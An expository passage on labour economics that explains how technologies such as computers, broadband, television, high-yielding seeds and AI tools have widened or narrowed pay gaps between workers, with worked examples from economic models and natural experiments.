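where w_S and w_U are the wages of skilled and unskilled workers, S and U are their numbers, and ln is the natural logarithm. D is the relative demand for skilled workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other. When σ is high, a small change in relative wages persuades them to switch, so a shortage of graduates has little effect on graduates' pay.

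The formula follows from a model of production much like Galor and Weil's, with two kinds of worker in place of machinery and mental labour:

Y = [(aS)^ρ + (bU)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The terms a and b are the productivity of the two groups. If each worker earns what they add to output, the wage ratio is (a/b)^ρ × (S/U)^(ρ−1). Taking logarithms and writing σ for 1/(1 − ρ) gives the formula above, with D equal to (σ − 1) × ln(a/b).

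That last expression implies that a technology that makes skilled workers more productive raises their relative pay only if σ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, employers can't make much use of the extra skilled output without more unskilled workers to go with it, and the skill premium falls.

Katz and the economist Kevin Murphy estimated in 1992 that σ was about 1.4 for American college and high school graduates, and many later studies have used a similar figure. Suppose that relative demand for college graduates grows by 3.5 per cent a year and their relative numbers by 2.1 per cent. The premium then rises by (3.5 − 2.1) / 1.4, or 1 per cent a year. If college graduates begin by earning 1.5 times as much as high school graduates, they will earn about 1.83 times as much after 20 years. If their relative numbers also grew by 3.5 per cent a year, the premium would not change, and if they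 grew by 4.9 per cent, it would fall by 1 per cent a year.

Between 1850 and 1880, the number of white-collar workers for every low-skilled worker rose by about 77 per cent in Katz and Margo's figures, while clerks' pay advantage over labourers rose by only 7 per cent between the 1840s and the 1870s. If σ was also 1.4 then, which is a guess, demand for white-collar workers relative to low-skilled workers nearly doubled in 30 years, growing at about 2.2 per cent a year. The premium barely moved because schools produced qualified workers almost as fast as demand for them grew.

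Pay gaps by education in the United States shrank between 1915 and 1980, then widened sharply. Goldin and Katz (2012) attribute the narrowing mainly to a supply of skills that grew faster than demand. Katz and Margo report that demand for skilled workers does not seem to have grown any faster after 1980 than before. Supply, however, grew more slowly. On this account, the graduate premium rose because fewer new graduates were arriving to offset a rise in demand that technology had been driving for decades, not because computers suddenly increased demand.

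### Computers and routine tasks

The race formula has only two kinds of worker, so it can't describe an economy in which workers in the middle lose ground to those above and below them. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, looked at tasks instead. A conventional computer program follows explicit instructions, so it can take over work whose steps can be written down, such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive assembly. Managing people, diagnosing a fault, writing a persuasive argument and cleaning a hotel room did not fit that description. Computers replaced people at the routine tasks and made some of the others more valuable, especially analysis and complex communication. The paper estimated that these changes explained about 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

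This pattern lies behind the reversal in the relative pay of accounting and inventory clerks after 1980. It also appears in Katz and Margo's occupational counts. Between 1980 and 2010, the share of Americans in professional, technical and managerial jobs rose from about 28 to 39 per cent, while the share in clerical, sales, craft and farming jobs fell from 39 to 32 per cent. The share in service jobs, many of them poorly paid, grew from 13 to 16 per cent. Katz and Margo see a parallel with the nineteenth-century factory, where machines took over artisans' tasks and created some jobs that required more skill and others that required less.

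The boundary between the two kinds of task depended on what software could do at the time. Generative AI can draft an argument without anyone writing down the steps, so the 2003 analysis gives no reason to think that the analytical and writing tasks that gained from computers are safe from automation.

Most of the change in work happened within occupations, not through people moving between them. Nedelkoska, Gadgin Matha and colleagues (2021), in *Eight Decades of Changes in Occupational Tasks*, used a language model to classify the job descriptions in official American handbooks dating back to 1939. They also listed the tools that workers used in the 1940s and predicted from them which jobs would later adopt computers. Jobs that relied on typewriters and engineering instruments mostly adopted them, while jobs that relied on cranes and tractors mostly did not.

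The researchers then estimated how computers affected the pay gap between men and women, which is a good test of the idea that women gain as work comes to depend less on physical strength and more on cognitive ability. Between 1970 and 2019, women's average hourly pay rose from 68 to 83 per cent of men's. Women moved into computer-using occupations faster than men, and because those jobs paid above the average, this narrowed the gap by 3.3 percentage points. But computers also raised men's pay more than women's, which widened the gap by 5.8 points. Jobs that men had traditionally held, such as engineering, gained more from computers than clerical jobs did, and men gained more even within the same occupation. Overall, computers widened the gap by about 2.5 points, so it narrowed for other reasons.

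The larger figure is open to doubt because men's pay was already rising faster between 1940 and 1970, before computers were common, in the occupations that would later adopt them. Nedelkoska and colleagues allowed for this earlier trend in their preferred estimates of men's pay growth and still found an effect of computers, but a smaller one. They also had no measure of computer use before 2000 and assumed that it was close to zero in 1970. The narrowing through job changes passes the same check, since women were not moving into these occupations any faster before 1970. Even so, the study suggests that a higher price for cognitive skill need not bring women's pay closer to men's, contrary to a simple reading of Bacolod and Blum, because the price can rise faster in the jobs men hold.

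### Unions, trade and the minimum wage

Economists cannot observe D, the demand for skill, directly, so they infer it from the premium and the number of workers. Their estimate therefore includes the effect of anything else that raised graduates' relative pay. Three explanations other than technology come up most often.

Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, and inflation cut its purchasing power by about 30 per cent. David Card and John DiNardo (2002) gave this a large role in rising wage inequality, and they pointed out that overall inequality levelled off in the 1990s although computers kept improving. That is a serious problem for any theory in which better computers simply mean more inequality. It is less of a problem for the task-based version, because from the late 1980s the gap between the middle and the bottom of the pay distribution stopped growing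 while the gap between the top and the middle kept widening. The minimum wage can explain a good deal about the bottom half, but it can hardly explain why well-paid professionals pulled away from people on middling wages, few of whom earn close to the minimum.

Union membership among men in private firms fell from 34 per cent in 1973 to 8 per cent in 2007. The sociologists Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld (2011) attributed between a fifth and a third of the growth in hourly wage inequality to the decline of unions, partly because strong unions had also kept up pay in non-union firms. They found an effect of about the same size for education. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because employers who can automate a job or move it abroad can also resist a union more easily.

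Imports from poorer countries reduced demand for less educated workers in competing industries, but their timing does not match the rise in the graduate premium well. The premium rose quickly in the 1980s, while the surge of Chinese imports came mostly after 2000. Under standard trade theory, firms in every industry should also economise on graduates as they become more expensive, but firms within the same industry hired more of them. Technology also caused some of the trade, since, as Katz and Margo note, computers made it cheaper for firms to send office work overseas.

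These shares overlap, so technology's share can't be calculated by adding them up and taking the remainder. The case for technology as a cause is strongest for the gap between the top and the middle, and for the long run. The demand for educated workers grew in nearly every decade of the twentieth century, including those when unions were gaining members and the minimum wage was rising. The case is weaker for the sudden widening of the 1980s, because growth in the number of graduates slowed, the minimum wage fell and unions declined at about the same time.

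### The graduate premium up to 2024

By 2010 the American college premium had climbed back to at least its 1915 level, but it has since stopped rising. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, median weekly earnings for full-time workers aged 25 or over in 2019 were $1,248 for those whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree and $746 for those with only a high school diploma, a ratio of 1.67. In 2024 the figures were $1,543 and $930, a ratio of 1.66.

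In terms of the race, a flat premium means that demand for graduates grew only as fast as their numbers. It does not show why, and a steady ratio can hide changes among particular groups, such as recent graduates. Not all of the 66 per cent is a return to what people learn in college, because those who finish a degree tend to have scored higher on cognitive tests before they enrolled.

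## Studies of single technologies as they spread

National wage figures combine the effects of technology, unions and the minimum wage, so economists have to infer how much each contributed. Natural experiments help isolate the effect of technology because new technology rarely reaches every place at once. Suppose fast internet reaches one town in 2003 and a similar town in 2006. If graduates' pay rises by 5 per cent between 2002 and 2005 in the first town and by 3 per cent in the second, fast internet probably raised pay by about 2 per cent. A fall in the value of the minimum wage would have affected both towns, so it would not explain the difference.

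This comparison only works if nothing else explains why pay grew faster in the town that got the technology early. If a phone company began with towns that were about to boom, its cables would look more valuable than they were. Researchers therefore look for technologies whose spread depended on something like mountains or a government timetable, and they check whether pay was already growing faster in the places that got the technology first.

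The method can overstate what the technology did for the country as a whole if firms in the connected town take customers from firms in the other one and pay falls there. It can also easily miss slow responses, such as more teenagers staying on at school. A five-year study of Norway's milking machines would have found only harm to women, because their recovery began around the fifteenth year.

### Graduates and broadband in Norway

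In the late 1990s the Norwegian parliament decided to make broadband available nationwide at a uniform price. The state-owned company Telenor had to install access points place by place, and because of limited funds, mountains and fjords, some municipalities got broadband years later than others. Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, used these delays to study pay and output across 428 municipalities between 2001 and 2007. The timing had no visible connection with a municipality's industries, its workers' education or its earlier wage growth. Towns and cities got broadband sooner until 2002, but the main results held when the researchers left out Oslo and the other big cities.

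Norway's broadband expansion had raised graduates' hourly pay by an estimated 1.8 per cent by 2007 and lowered non-graduates' by an estimated 0.6 per cent. The loss for non-graduates is small enough that it could be due to chance. It is clearer for people who had not finished high school, whose hourly pay was about 1.1 per cent lower where every household could get broadband than where none could. Graduates earned roughly 30 per cent more than non-graduates in 2007, and these estimates imply that broadband accounted for about 3 percentage points of that gap.

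Broadband changed what workers added to output much more than it changed their wages. Before broadband, a firm that spent 10 per cent more on graduates produced about 1.4 per cent more value. With full coverage, it produced 2.1 per cent more. For the same increase in spending on workers without a high school diploma, the increase in value fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent. Akerman and colleagues calculate that only about a fifth of the rise in graduates' productivity reached their pay in the short run, so firms kept most of the gain.

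The likely reason is the jobs that graduates do. Two-thirds of them worked in professional and managerial occupations, compared with 14 per cent of non-graduates. When broadband coverage rose by 10 percentage points, pay in jobs with a lot of analysis and problem-solving rose by 0.9 per cent relative to jobs with little. Pay in jobs with a lot of routine work fell by 0.2 per cent relative to jobs with little, and the amount of manual work made no difference. These estimates barely changed after controlling for education. Autor, Levy and Murnane's account of computers and routine tasks would predict the same pattern.

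The researchers could not see how firms reorganised their work, so the explanation relies on this pattern in wages. The firms that adopted broadband quickly also already employed more graduates and used more computers than other firms. A firm with few graduates or computers might have gained less.

### Television stations and superstars

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen proposed a theory of why a few people in some professions earn far more than their nearest rivals. It applies when customers do not consider two mediocre performers a substitute for one excellent one, and when a technology lets the excellent performer serve many more customers at little extra cost. Customers who used to settle for the best local performer can then choose the best in the country. The technology turns a modest difference in talent into a very large difference in income without changing anyone's talent.

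Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, sets out a simple version in which each theatre hires one performer and earns

revenue = π(st)^(1/φ)

where s is the size of the theatre, t is the performer's talent, π is the price of entertainment and φ measures how hard it is to expand the audience. Better performers work in bigger theatres. Suppose that π is 1 and that s times t is 100 for the best act and 64 for the runner-up. If φ is 2, the two acts bring in 10 and 8, a ratio of 1.25. If a new technology reduces φ to 1, they bring in 100 and 64, a ratio of 1.56. The model also predicts that performers in the middle will lose work as audiences move to the stars.

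Koenig used the spread of American television to test this. Successful entertainers had typically played to a few hundred people at a time, and a television station increased that audience about tenfold. Early stations had to film most shows live near their antennas, so each city with a station had its own television performers. The Federal Communications Commission licensed the stations and decided which places came first using fixed characteristics such as population. Koenig compared 722 local labour markets using census records from 1940 to 1970 for actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers.

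A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers in the top 1 per cent of all American earners, from 4 to 8 per cent. Between the 95th and 99th percentiles, the increase was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Jobs that paid between the 25th and 90th percentiles became scarcer, and poorly paid jobs became more common. In areas that received a television signal, the number of entertainers fell by about 13 per cent, though the true figure could be anything from about 1 to over 20 per cent.

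Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian and played in a jewelled turban, became a local favourite on the Los Angeles station KTLA. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, stations could show recordings made elsewhere and no longer needed their own live performers. By the 1960s Pandit was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at the openings of shopping malls. In the census figures for 1970, entertainers in areas with early stations were no longer more likely to be among the top earners than entertainers elsewhere, once Koenig had allowed for the new national centres of filming.

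The strongest check uses a four-year freeze on new licences. The commission stopped issuing them in 1948 after it discovered an error in the model it used to keep signals from interfering with each other, so some places that were next in line got no station. Entertainers' pay in those places did not change, which makes it unlikely that stations simply went to cities where entertainers were about to prosper anyway. In cities that did get stations, top incomes did not rise among doctors, engineers and managers.

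Koenig used the 1940 census to look up the earlier earnings of performers who were television stars in 1950. About 60 per cent had already been in the top tenth of earners, and fewer than 5 per cent in the bottom tenth. Past pay is a rough guide to talent, but this suggests that television mostly enlarged the lead of people who were already ahead, rather than rewarding a different talent from the stage. Koenig told the American Economic Association that such effects arise only in special circumstances, because in many jobs two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good one.

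### Schooling and new seeds in India

From the mid-1960s, Indian farmers could buy new high-yielding seeds as part of the Green Revolution. The seeds suited the soil and climate of some districts much better than others. Foster and Rosenzweig (1996), in *Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments*, used this difference to ask whether schooling becomes more valuable when methods of work change. They followed farm households over eleven years and estimated how profits depended on schooling, land, other assets and how much the new seeds raised local yields.

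Before the new seeds arrived, farmers with a primary education made about 10 per cent more profit than unschooled farmers with the same assets. Rosenzweig (2010), in *Microeconomic Approaches to Development*, reports that by the end of the period this gap had grown to 40 per cent in the states where farming had changed most, but had stayed the same where the seeds brought little benefit.

For example, suppose an unschooled farmer earned 1,000 rupees and a schooled one 1,100, and the seeds raised the unschooled farmer's profit by half. The unschooled farmer would then earn 1,500 rupees and the schooled one 2,100. Both would be better off, but the gap between them would have grown from 100 rupees to 600.

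Primary schools had taught these farmers nothing about the new seeds, so Rosenzweig concludes that schooling made it easier for them to learn. Schooling beyond the primary level made little difference, which suggests that basic reading and arithmetic were enough. Schooled farmers may instead have been quicker learners to begin with, which mattered only when there was something new to learn. Either way, farmers with a cognitive advantage gained more from the seeds, but if that advantage came before schooling, sending more children to school would do less to spread the gains.

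Foster and Rosenzweig found that the seeds also affected the next generation's schooling, as families invested more in education when its returns rose. Landless families had less reason to do so because schooling brought little return in work outside farming. Rosenzweig found that the government's school-building programme only partly offset their incentive to cut back on schooling. The seeds may therefore have widened the ability gap between farmers' and labourers' children, as well as the pay gap between their parents.

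### Taxi drivers in Yokohama

AI Navi, an app for taxi drivers, used recent driving records to forecast where passengers would be and drew a suggested route on the driver's screen. It was not generative AI, but it took over a skill that separates good taxi drivers from poor ones. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) studies a free trial of the app in Yokohama, Japan, in December 2019. Excluding breaks, drivers there spent 58 per cent of their working time looking for passengers, and they usually earned 45 to 60 per cent of the fares they collected.

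The data covered 62,309 searches by 520 drivers. The researchers measured each driver's skill by how quickly they had found passengers in October and November, allowing for the district and the hour. The measure includes driving technique as well as the ability to predict demand.

The app reduced drivers' search time by an estimated 5 per cent or so, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 9 per cent. Average searches were longer with the app on (15.6 minutes) than off (11.7 minutes), but drivers tended to turn it on when business was slow. The researchers therefore compared each driver's searches with and without the app, adjusting for district, date and hour. As a further check, they used the place where the previous passenger got out, because the passenger had chosen it and drivers turned the app on sooner in unfamiliar districts. Both methods gave about the same reduction.

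The least skilled third of drivers cut their search time by 7.4 per cent and the middle third by 6.1 per cent, while the most skilled third saved almost nothing. The least skilled third took about 1.67 times as long as the most skilled to find a passenger without the app and about 1.55 times as long with it. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the gap narrowed by 14 per cent, so most of it remained. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Watanabe 2025), a set of slides by one of the researchers, puts the saving for low-skilled drivers at 8 per cent and the narrowing of the gap at 13 per cent.

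Drivers in the top half by skill followed the suggested routes 64 per cent of the time, and those in the bottom half 62 per cent, so the skilled drivers were not simply ignoring the advice. They probably already knew what the app suggested. The average fare did not change, so the app was not sending weaker drivers to passengers who wanted shorter rides.

The 14 per cent narrowing applies only to searches with the app on, and drivers used it in just 5 per cent of all searches. More than 60 per cent of drivers never tried it. So over the whole month, the app closed less than 1 per cent of the gap between the most and least skilled drivers. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that the time saved, about a minute per search, was too small for many drivers to notice.

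The study has no data on earnings, though drivers on commission should earn more if they find passengers faster. The larger uncertainty is what would happen if every driver in the city used the app. Drivers might then compete for the same passengers, and one driver's gain would be another's loss, unless shorter waits led more people to take taxis.

Easier work may also attract new drivers, an effect that a trial among existing drivers can't measure. *Deskilling tech levels the job market for ride hail drivers* (Acevedo, 2026) describes a study by Ong and Png in which navigation apps allowed people with little knowledge of local roads to work as drivers. One driver told the researchers, "Without the map app, I simply could not do the job." Newcomers benefit from this easier entry, but it could hold down the pay of experienced drivers.

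### Instructions, information and audiences

Broadband and AI Navi both delivered information, but broadband widened the skill gap while AI Navi narrowed it. AI Navi turned its data into a route that drivers could follow without understanding the reason for it. Broadband gave Norwegian professionals quicker access to information and to other people, but they still had to interpret what they learned. Indian farmers likewise had to work out how to grow the new seeds. Broadband and the new seeds both left people with more to interpret, and people with more schooling were better at that.

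This explanation fits the results, but none of the studies tests it directly. Researchers could test it by showing some taxi drivers a route and others only the demand forecast for each district. If the explanation is right, the best drivers should gain more from the forecast than from the route.

Television changed the work of performing very little, but it let one performer reach many more people. A taxi driver can carry only one party at a time, so no app could let the best driver in Yokohama take over the city's passengers. Other kinds of work don't have this limit. If AI let one good lawyer handle ten times as many clients, lawyers' pay could become more unequal even as the same software made their drafts more similar.

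These studies also measure different gaps. The taxi study compares people within one occupation over a month, while the broadband study compares the pay of graduates and non-graduates across an economy over several years, so both results could hold at once. A tool's effect on the gap may also change direction as the tool improves, as it does in the model in Benzell and Myers's *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025).

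## Economic models of when a machine narrows or widens a gap

Economists use formal models to work out which workers should gain most as a machine improves. Benzell and Myers designed theirs to interpret experiments in which researchers give some workers a new tool and record who gets better. The job and the workers stay the same, and only the machine changes.

### A job made of two tasks

The simplest version of the model has a job with two tasks. If the tasks are drafting a report and checking it, each worker produces

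output = √(skill at drafting × skill at checking)

A worker hands a task to the machine only when the machine does it better, and the machine's capability then replaces the worker's skill in the formula. Because the formula multiplies draft quality by checking skill, a better draft helps a worker more if they are good at checking.

Suppose a strong worker has a skill of 4 at drafting and 8 at checking, while a weak worker has 1 and 2. The strong worker is four times as good at both tasks and produces four times as much. Their employer then buys a machine that can draft but can't check.

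| Machine's capability at drafting | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 5.66 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 2.00 | 3.66 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 8.49 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 11.31 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 2.0 |

Until the machine reaches a capability of 4, only the weak worker benefits from using it, so the gap narrows. Above 4, both workers use it and produce equally good drafts, but the strong worker checks better and so gains more output from each improvement in the machine. The absolute gap then grows, returning to its original size when capability reaches 9 and exceeding it after that. It grows faster when the difference in checking skill is larger, and would grow twice as fast if the strong worker's checking skill were 18 instead of 8.

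The relative gap falls from 4 to 2 and stays there. A researcher who compared ratios would correctly conclude that the machine had permanently halved inequality, and one who compared differences would correctly conclude that it had first reduced inequality and then increased it. Benzell and Myers use the difference, as many of the experiments do. Studies of the skill premium use ratios, so they would not show the widening in this example.

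The steady ratio depends on the square-root formula, however. Benzell and Myers also analyse a more general one, of the same type as the formula behind the race between education and technology:

output = [½(x^ρ + y^ρ)]^(1/ρ)

Here x and y are the skills at the two tasks, or the machine's capability where the worker uses it, and ρ measures how far good work on one task can make up for poor work on the other. If ρ is −1, good work on one task makes up for very little. The relative gap in the example then falls from 4 to 2 as before, but climbs back to 3 when the machine reaches 16 and approaches 4 as the machine improves further. If ρ is 1, output is the average of x and y. The absolute gap then falls from 4.5 to 3 and stays there, while the relative gap keeps shrinking. Whether a very capable drafting machine restores the strong worker's lead therefore depends on how much damage bad checking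 does, and in a job where one missed error ruins the report, the lead should return in full.

Adding a second machine that can check could close the gap. With capabilities of 4 at drafting and 8 at checking, the two machines would bring both workers to an output of 5.66, whereas a drafting machine alone can never reduce the gap below 2.83. Benzell and Myers conclude that the shortest path to equality is balanced progress across tasks. Complete equality is possible in the model only because machines can do every task. In a real job, people would still differ in how well they did the tasks left to them.

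In the formal model in *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work* (2025), the gap between two workers can similarly shrink a good deal if the AI outperforms the weaker one by enough. Benzell and Myers think most experiments with AI have found a narrower gap because the systems were better than the weakest workers but not yet better than the strongest. If so, the same experiments could find a wider gap with a more capable system.

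### Workers who are good at different things

In the example above, the better drafter was also the better checker. Now suppose the strong worker has a skill of 4 at drafting and 1 at checking, and the weak worker has 1 at drafting and 2 at checking. Their outputs are 2 and 1.41, and the effect of a machine depends on which task it does.

| Machine | Initially strong worker | Initially weak worker | Who leads, and by how much |
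|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.41 | Strong, by 0.59 |
| Drafts at 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | Neither |
| Drafts at 4 | 2.00 | 2.83 | Weak, by 0.83 |
| Drafts at 9 | 3.00 | 4.24 | Weak, by 1.24 |
| Checks at 2 | 2.83 | 1.41 | Strong, by 1.41 |
| Checks at 9 | 6.00 | 3.00 | Strong, by 3.00 |

The checking machine widens the gap from the start because the strong worker is the first to need it. The drafting machine closes the gap and then reverses it, much as a forklift can put a weak worker with good coordination ahead of a strong one with poor eyesight. When the drafting machine's capability reaches about 3.3, the gap is 0.59 again, but the other worker is ahead. A researcher who measured only the size of the gap before and after would miss the reversal, so Benzell and Myers recommend tracking individual workers over time.

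They also show that the way firms hire can produce this pattern. Suppose a firm employs only people whose output is 4. Its employees might have drafting and checking skills of 2 and 8, 4 and 4, or 8 and 2. Someone with 8 and 8 could get a job at a better firm, and this firm would turn down someone with 1 and 1. So among its employees, the better drafters are the worse checkers, even if good drafters in the general population tend to be good checkers too.

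Benzell and Myers prove this by adapting a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, in which a firm's output is the product of its workers' outputs, so firms with good workers gain most from hiring more of them. They assume a particular bell-shaped distribution of skills and find that the correlation inside each firm is

r_firm = −exp[−s²(1 − r)/2]

where r is the correlation in the population and s is the standard deviation, both measured on the logarithms of the skills. If r is 0.6 and s is 0.5, the correlation within a firm is −0.95. That is surely too extreme, because the proof requires firms to sort workers perfectly. If firms hired at random, the correlation would be the same inside them as outside. Real firms presumably fall somewhere between, so a trial at one selective company could give a different answer from a trial of the same software on the general public.

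### Muscle and mind in the model

The comparison between physical strength and cognitive ability therefore depends partly on which abilities are correlated. In the studies that Benzell and Myers review, mathematical and verbal skills have a correlation of about 0.7. Estimates range from 0.1 to 0.7 for cognitive and social skills, and from −0.4 to 0.1 for cognitive and manual skills. Social and manual skills have the most negative correlations, at roughly −0.4 to −0.6.

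Benzell and Myers added their own figures from 1,618 working Americans who had taken the SAT. The correlation between their math and verbal scores was 0.61 overall. It was nearly 0.8 in some fields, including cleaning and food preparation, and between 0.3 and 0.5 in others, including legal services. No industry or occupation had a negative correlation.

These figures fit the idea that a forklift changes which workers do best, while a machine that takes over one kind of thinking leaves mostly the same people ahead. As a thinking machine improves, the model predicts that the gap will narrow until the machine outperforms the best workers at its task, then widen again in absolute terms.

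AI could change the ranking of workers more like a forklift does if it took over most of the thinking in a job and left the manual work or the work with other people. In the model, an analyst who is clever but awkward with clients would lose ground to a colleague who is less clever but better with clients.

These correlations are only a rough guide. "Manual skill" usually covers more than strength, and mathematics and verbal reasoning are much broader than tasks such as drafting a memo or spotting a mistake in one. Benzell and Myers recommend that future experiments measure how skilled participants are at each task and how the machine compares.

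### Easy tasks, expert tasks and entry to a job

Benzell and Myers compare people who already do the same job. Autor and Thompson instead make the simplifying assumption that everyone qualified for a job produces the same amount in it, and ability matters because it determines which jobs a person can enter. Their 2024 lecture, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, begins with two American jobs that both involve preventing collisions. The median crossing guard earned $36,370 a year and the median air traffic controller $137,380. Almost any adult could learn to be a crossing guard, but few people have the training to direct aircraft.

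The model ranks tasks by the expertise they require. A person can do every task up to their own level and none above it, and can hold a job only if they can do all of its tasks that machines don't. Suppose the hardest task in a job ranks 60 on a scale of 100, and automation starts with the easiest expert tasks and moves up. As the machine takes over tasks ranked 30, 40 and 50, the workers spend more time on the hardest tasks and produce more. Nobody new can enter the job, because it still requires a level of 60, so pay rises. When the machine reaches 60, only tasks that anyone can do remain. Pay falls abruptly to the level of other unskilled jobs, and more people take up the work.

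In this model, automation raises total output if the machines are productive enough, but it always hurts the workers whose expertise the machines have just made unnecessary.

To test these ideas, Autor and Thompson measured the expertise in thousands of job tasks using the wording of official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They assumed that a specialised word usually signals specialised knowledge. Electricians, for instance, thread wire through "conduits", a word that is rare in ordinary reading and tends to appear in texts on the same subject. The researchers then used a language model to match tasks with similar meanings across the two years and identify which tasks each of 303 occupations had lost and gained.

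Their main example is accounting and inventory clerks, but they also discuss proofreaders and dispatchers. Proofreaders lost simple tasks, such as placing the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, so the average expertise of their work rose. Dispatchers, by contrast, lost expert tasks, such as rerouting telegraph and submarine cable circuits, so the average expertise of their work fell. The dispatcher example also shows a weakness in the method. Dispatchers probably stopped rerouting telegrams because people stopped sending them, not because a machine took over the task.

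Occupations whose average expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade had about 1.8 per cent higher pay growth and about 5 per cent lower employment growth than otherwise similar occupations. Separately, a 10 per cent increase in an occupation's number of tasks went with roughly 3 per cent higher pay and 14 per cent more employment. Extra tasks thus act like extra demand for the occupation's work, while extra expertise acts like a smaller supply of people able to do it.

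These figures are correlations, so Autor and Thompson also looked for a change that came from computers. Routine tasks made up half of all tasks in the 1977 descriptions and less than a third in 2018. They calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all its 1977 routine tasks, and used the result to predict changes in pay. Relative pay fell in occupations where the routine tasks required more expertise than the other tasks, and rose where they required less. This helps explain why computers reduced employment in routine jobs without consistently reducing pay in them.

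The evidence on employment is weaker. In the test using routine tasks, the estimated effect of expertise on employment is indistinguishable from zero across all occupations, but becomes ten times as large when Autor and Thompson leave out four of them, including telephone operators and textile machine operators, whose jobs largely disappeared. The model assumes that every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do, so it was bound to fail for these workers. It is reasonable to omit them when testing the theory, but a forecaster could not have known in advance which jobs to omit. The result of the simpler comparison, between actual changes in expertise and employment, holds with or without the four occupations.

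Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another explanation for the decline in accounting clerks. If each clerk can process more invoices and businesses don't need many more invoices processed, employers need fewer clerks. They rule this out in their model by assuming that customers will buy much more of an occupation's output as it gets cheaper.

The wording of job descriptions is also an imperfect measure of expertise. Dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much on average. Among managerial occupations, those with higher scores tend to pay less. Autor and Thompson attribute this to executive job descriptions, which score low because they are full of vague phrases about preparing plans and improving efficiency. This should be less of a problem when measuring changes within an occupation, because an executive's description is probably vague in both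 years. But changes in expertise alone account for only about 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth between occupations. The theory predicts the direction of the effect on pay fairly well, but it is much less useful for predicting how much a particular job will pay.

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply the argument to AI and say that the number of tasks a system can do is not enough to predict its effect. If AI takes over the paperwork in a well-paid job, the job's pay should rise further above the average, even if every worker in it now performs equally well. If AI takes over the expert part, more people can enter the job. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, call the opposing effects of higher output and less scarce expertise a "productivity–scarcity race".

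### Bottleneck tasks

In both models above, a machine can take over a task from a worker. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) argue in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* that people more often use current AI as a tool while still doing the task themselves. They develop two models of that case.

In one model, using AI well is a specialised skill that becomes useful in more tasks as AI improves. Progress in AI therefore tends to raise wage inequality, because it favours people with the skill. When more people have it, the economy gains more from each improvement in AI and inequality rises less. This is the race between education and technology again, with AI expertise in place of a college degree. Benzell and Myers leave this skill out, and acknowledge that their predictions would become less clear-cut if people who were good at using the machine tended to be worse at the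 rest of the job.

In the other model, which is about people's ordinary skills, AI tools change which tasks each person can do, and workers then move to the tasks that pay best. Total output depends heavily on tasks that few people can do, because these limit the rest of production. Wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks. An improvement in AI can affect productivity and inequality differently, so they may rise together at one stage and move in opposite directions at another.

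In a simplified example, an office has 90 people who can only draft reports and 10 who can only check them, and each report needs a day of drafting and a day of checking. The office can finish 10 reports a day, so most of the drafters have nothing useful to do. A tool that lets 20 of the drafters check reports would triple output to 30 a day and make checkers less scarce, so their pay advantage should shrink. A tool that lets 50 more people draft would add nothing to output, but it would increase competition for drafting jobs, which would lower drafters' pay and widen the gap.

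By this reasoning, a tool that helps weak workers most could still widen the pay gap if it helps them with a task that many people can already do. Teaching people the scarce task, or giving them a tool for it, would do more to narrow the gap. Agrawal and colleagues therefore emphasise education and training. Their argument is theoretical, though, and applying it would require identifying the bottlenecks in a real economy.

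### Workers who misjudge the machine

Benzell and Myers assume that workers know when the machine is better than they are, and use it only then. Using it too little or too much changes the result. In the example where the strong worker has skills of 4 and 8, a drafting machine with a capability of 4 should reduce the absolute gap from 4.24 to 2.83. If the weak worker is overconfident and refuses to use it, the gap doesn't change. A drafting machine with a capability of 2 should reduce the gap to 3.66, because only the weak worker should use it. If the strong worker uses it as well, an experimenter who looked only at the gap might count the result as a success, but the gap falls from 3.66 to 2 only because the strong worker's output drops from 5.66 to 4.

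Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested how well people judge their own ability. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. For half of the photographs, some participants also saw an AI system's estimate. The researchers told them the system was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best people.

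Each participant received a score for ability (how often their judgements were right) and one for calibration (how closely their confidence matched their accuracy). A well-calibrated person who claims to be 75 per cent sure is right 75 per cent of the time. The AI helped people of low ability most, as the two-task model would predict. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about 20 per cent more from the AI.

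People of low ability also tended to be worse at judging their own accuracy, so those with the most to gain were less likely to take good advice. Caplin and colleagues calculate that if everyone judged their own accuracy perfectly, the AI would narrow the performance gap nearly twice as much. They did not test this by training people to judge themselves better. The task, guessing ages, also requires no training, and professionals might know their own limits better.

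Professionals don't always manage it, though. Caplin and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and others (2023) in which radiologists examined chest X-rays with help from an AI system. The system was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but it did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists used its predictions but combined them badly with their own judgement.

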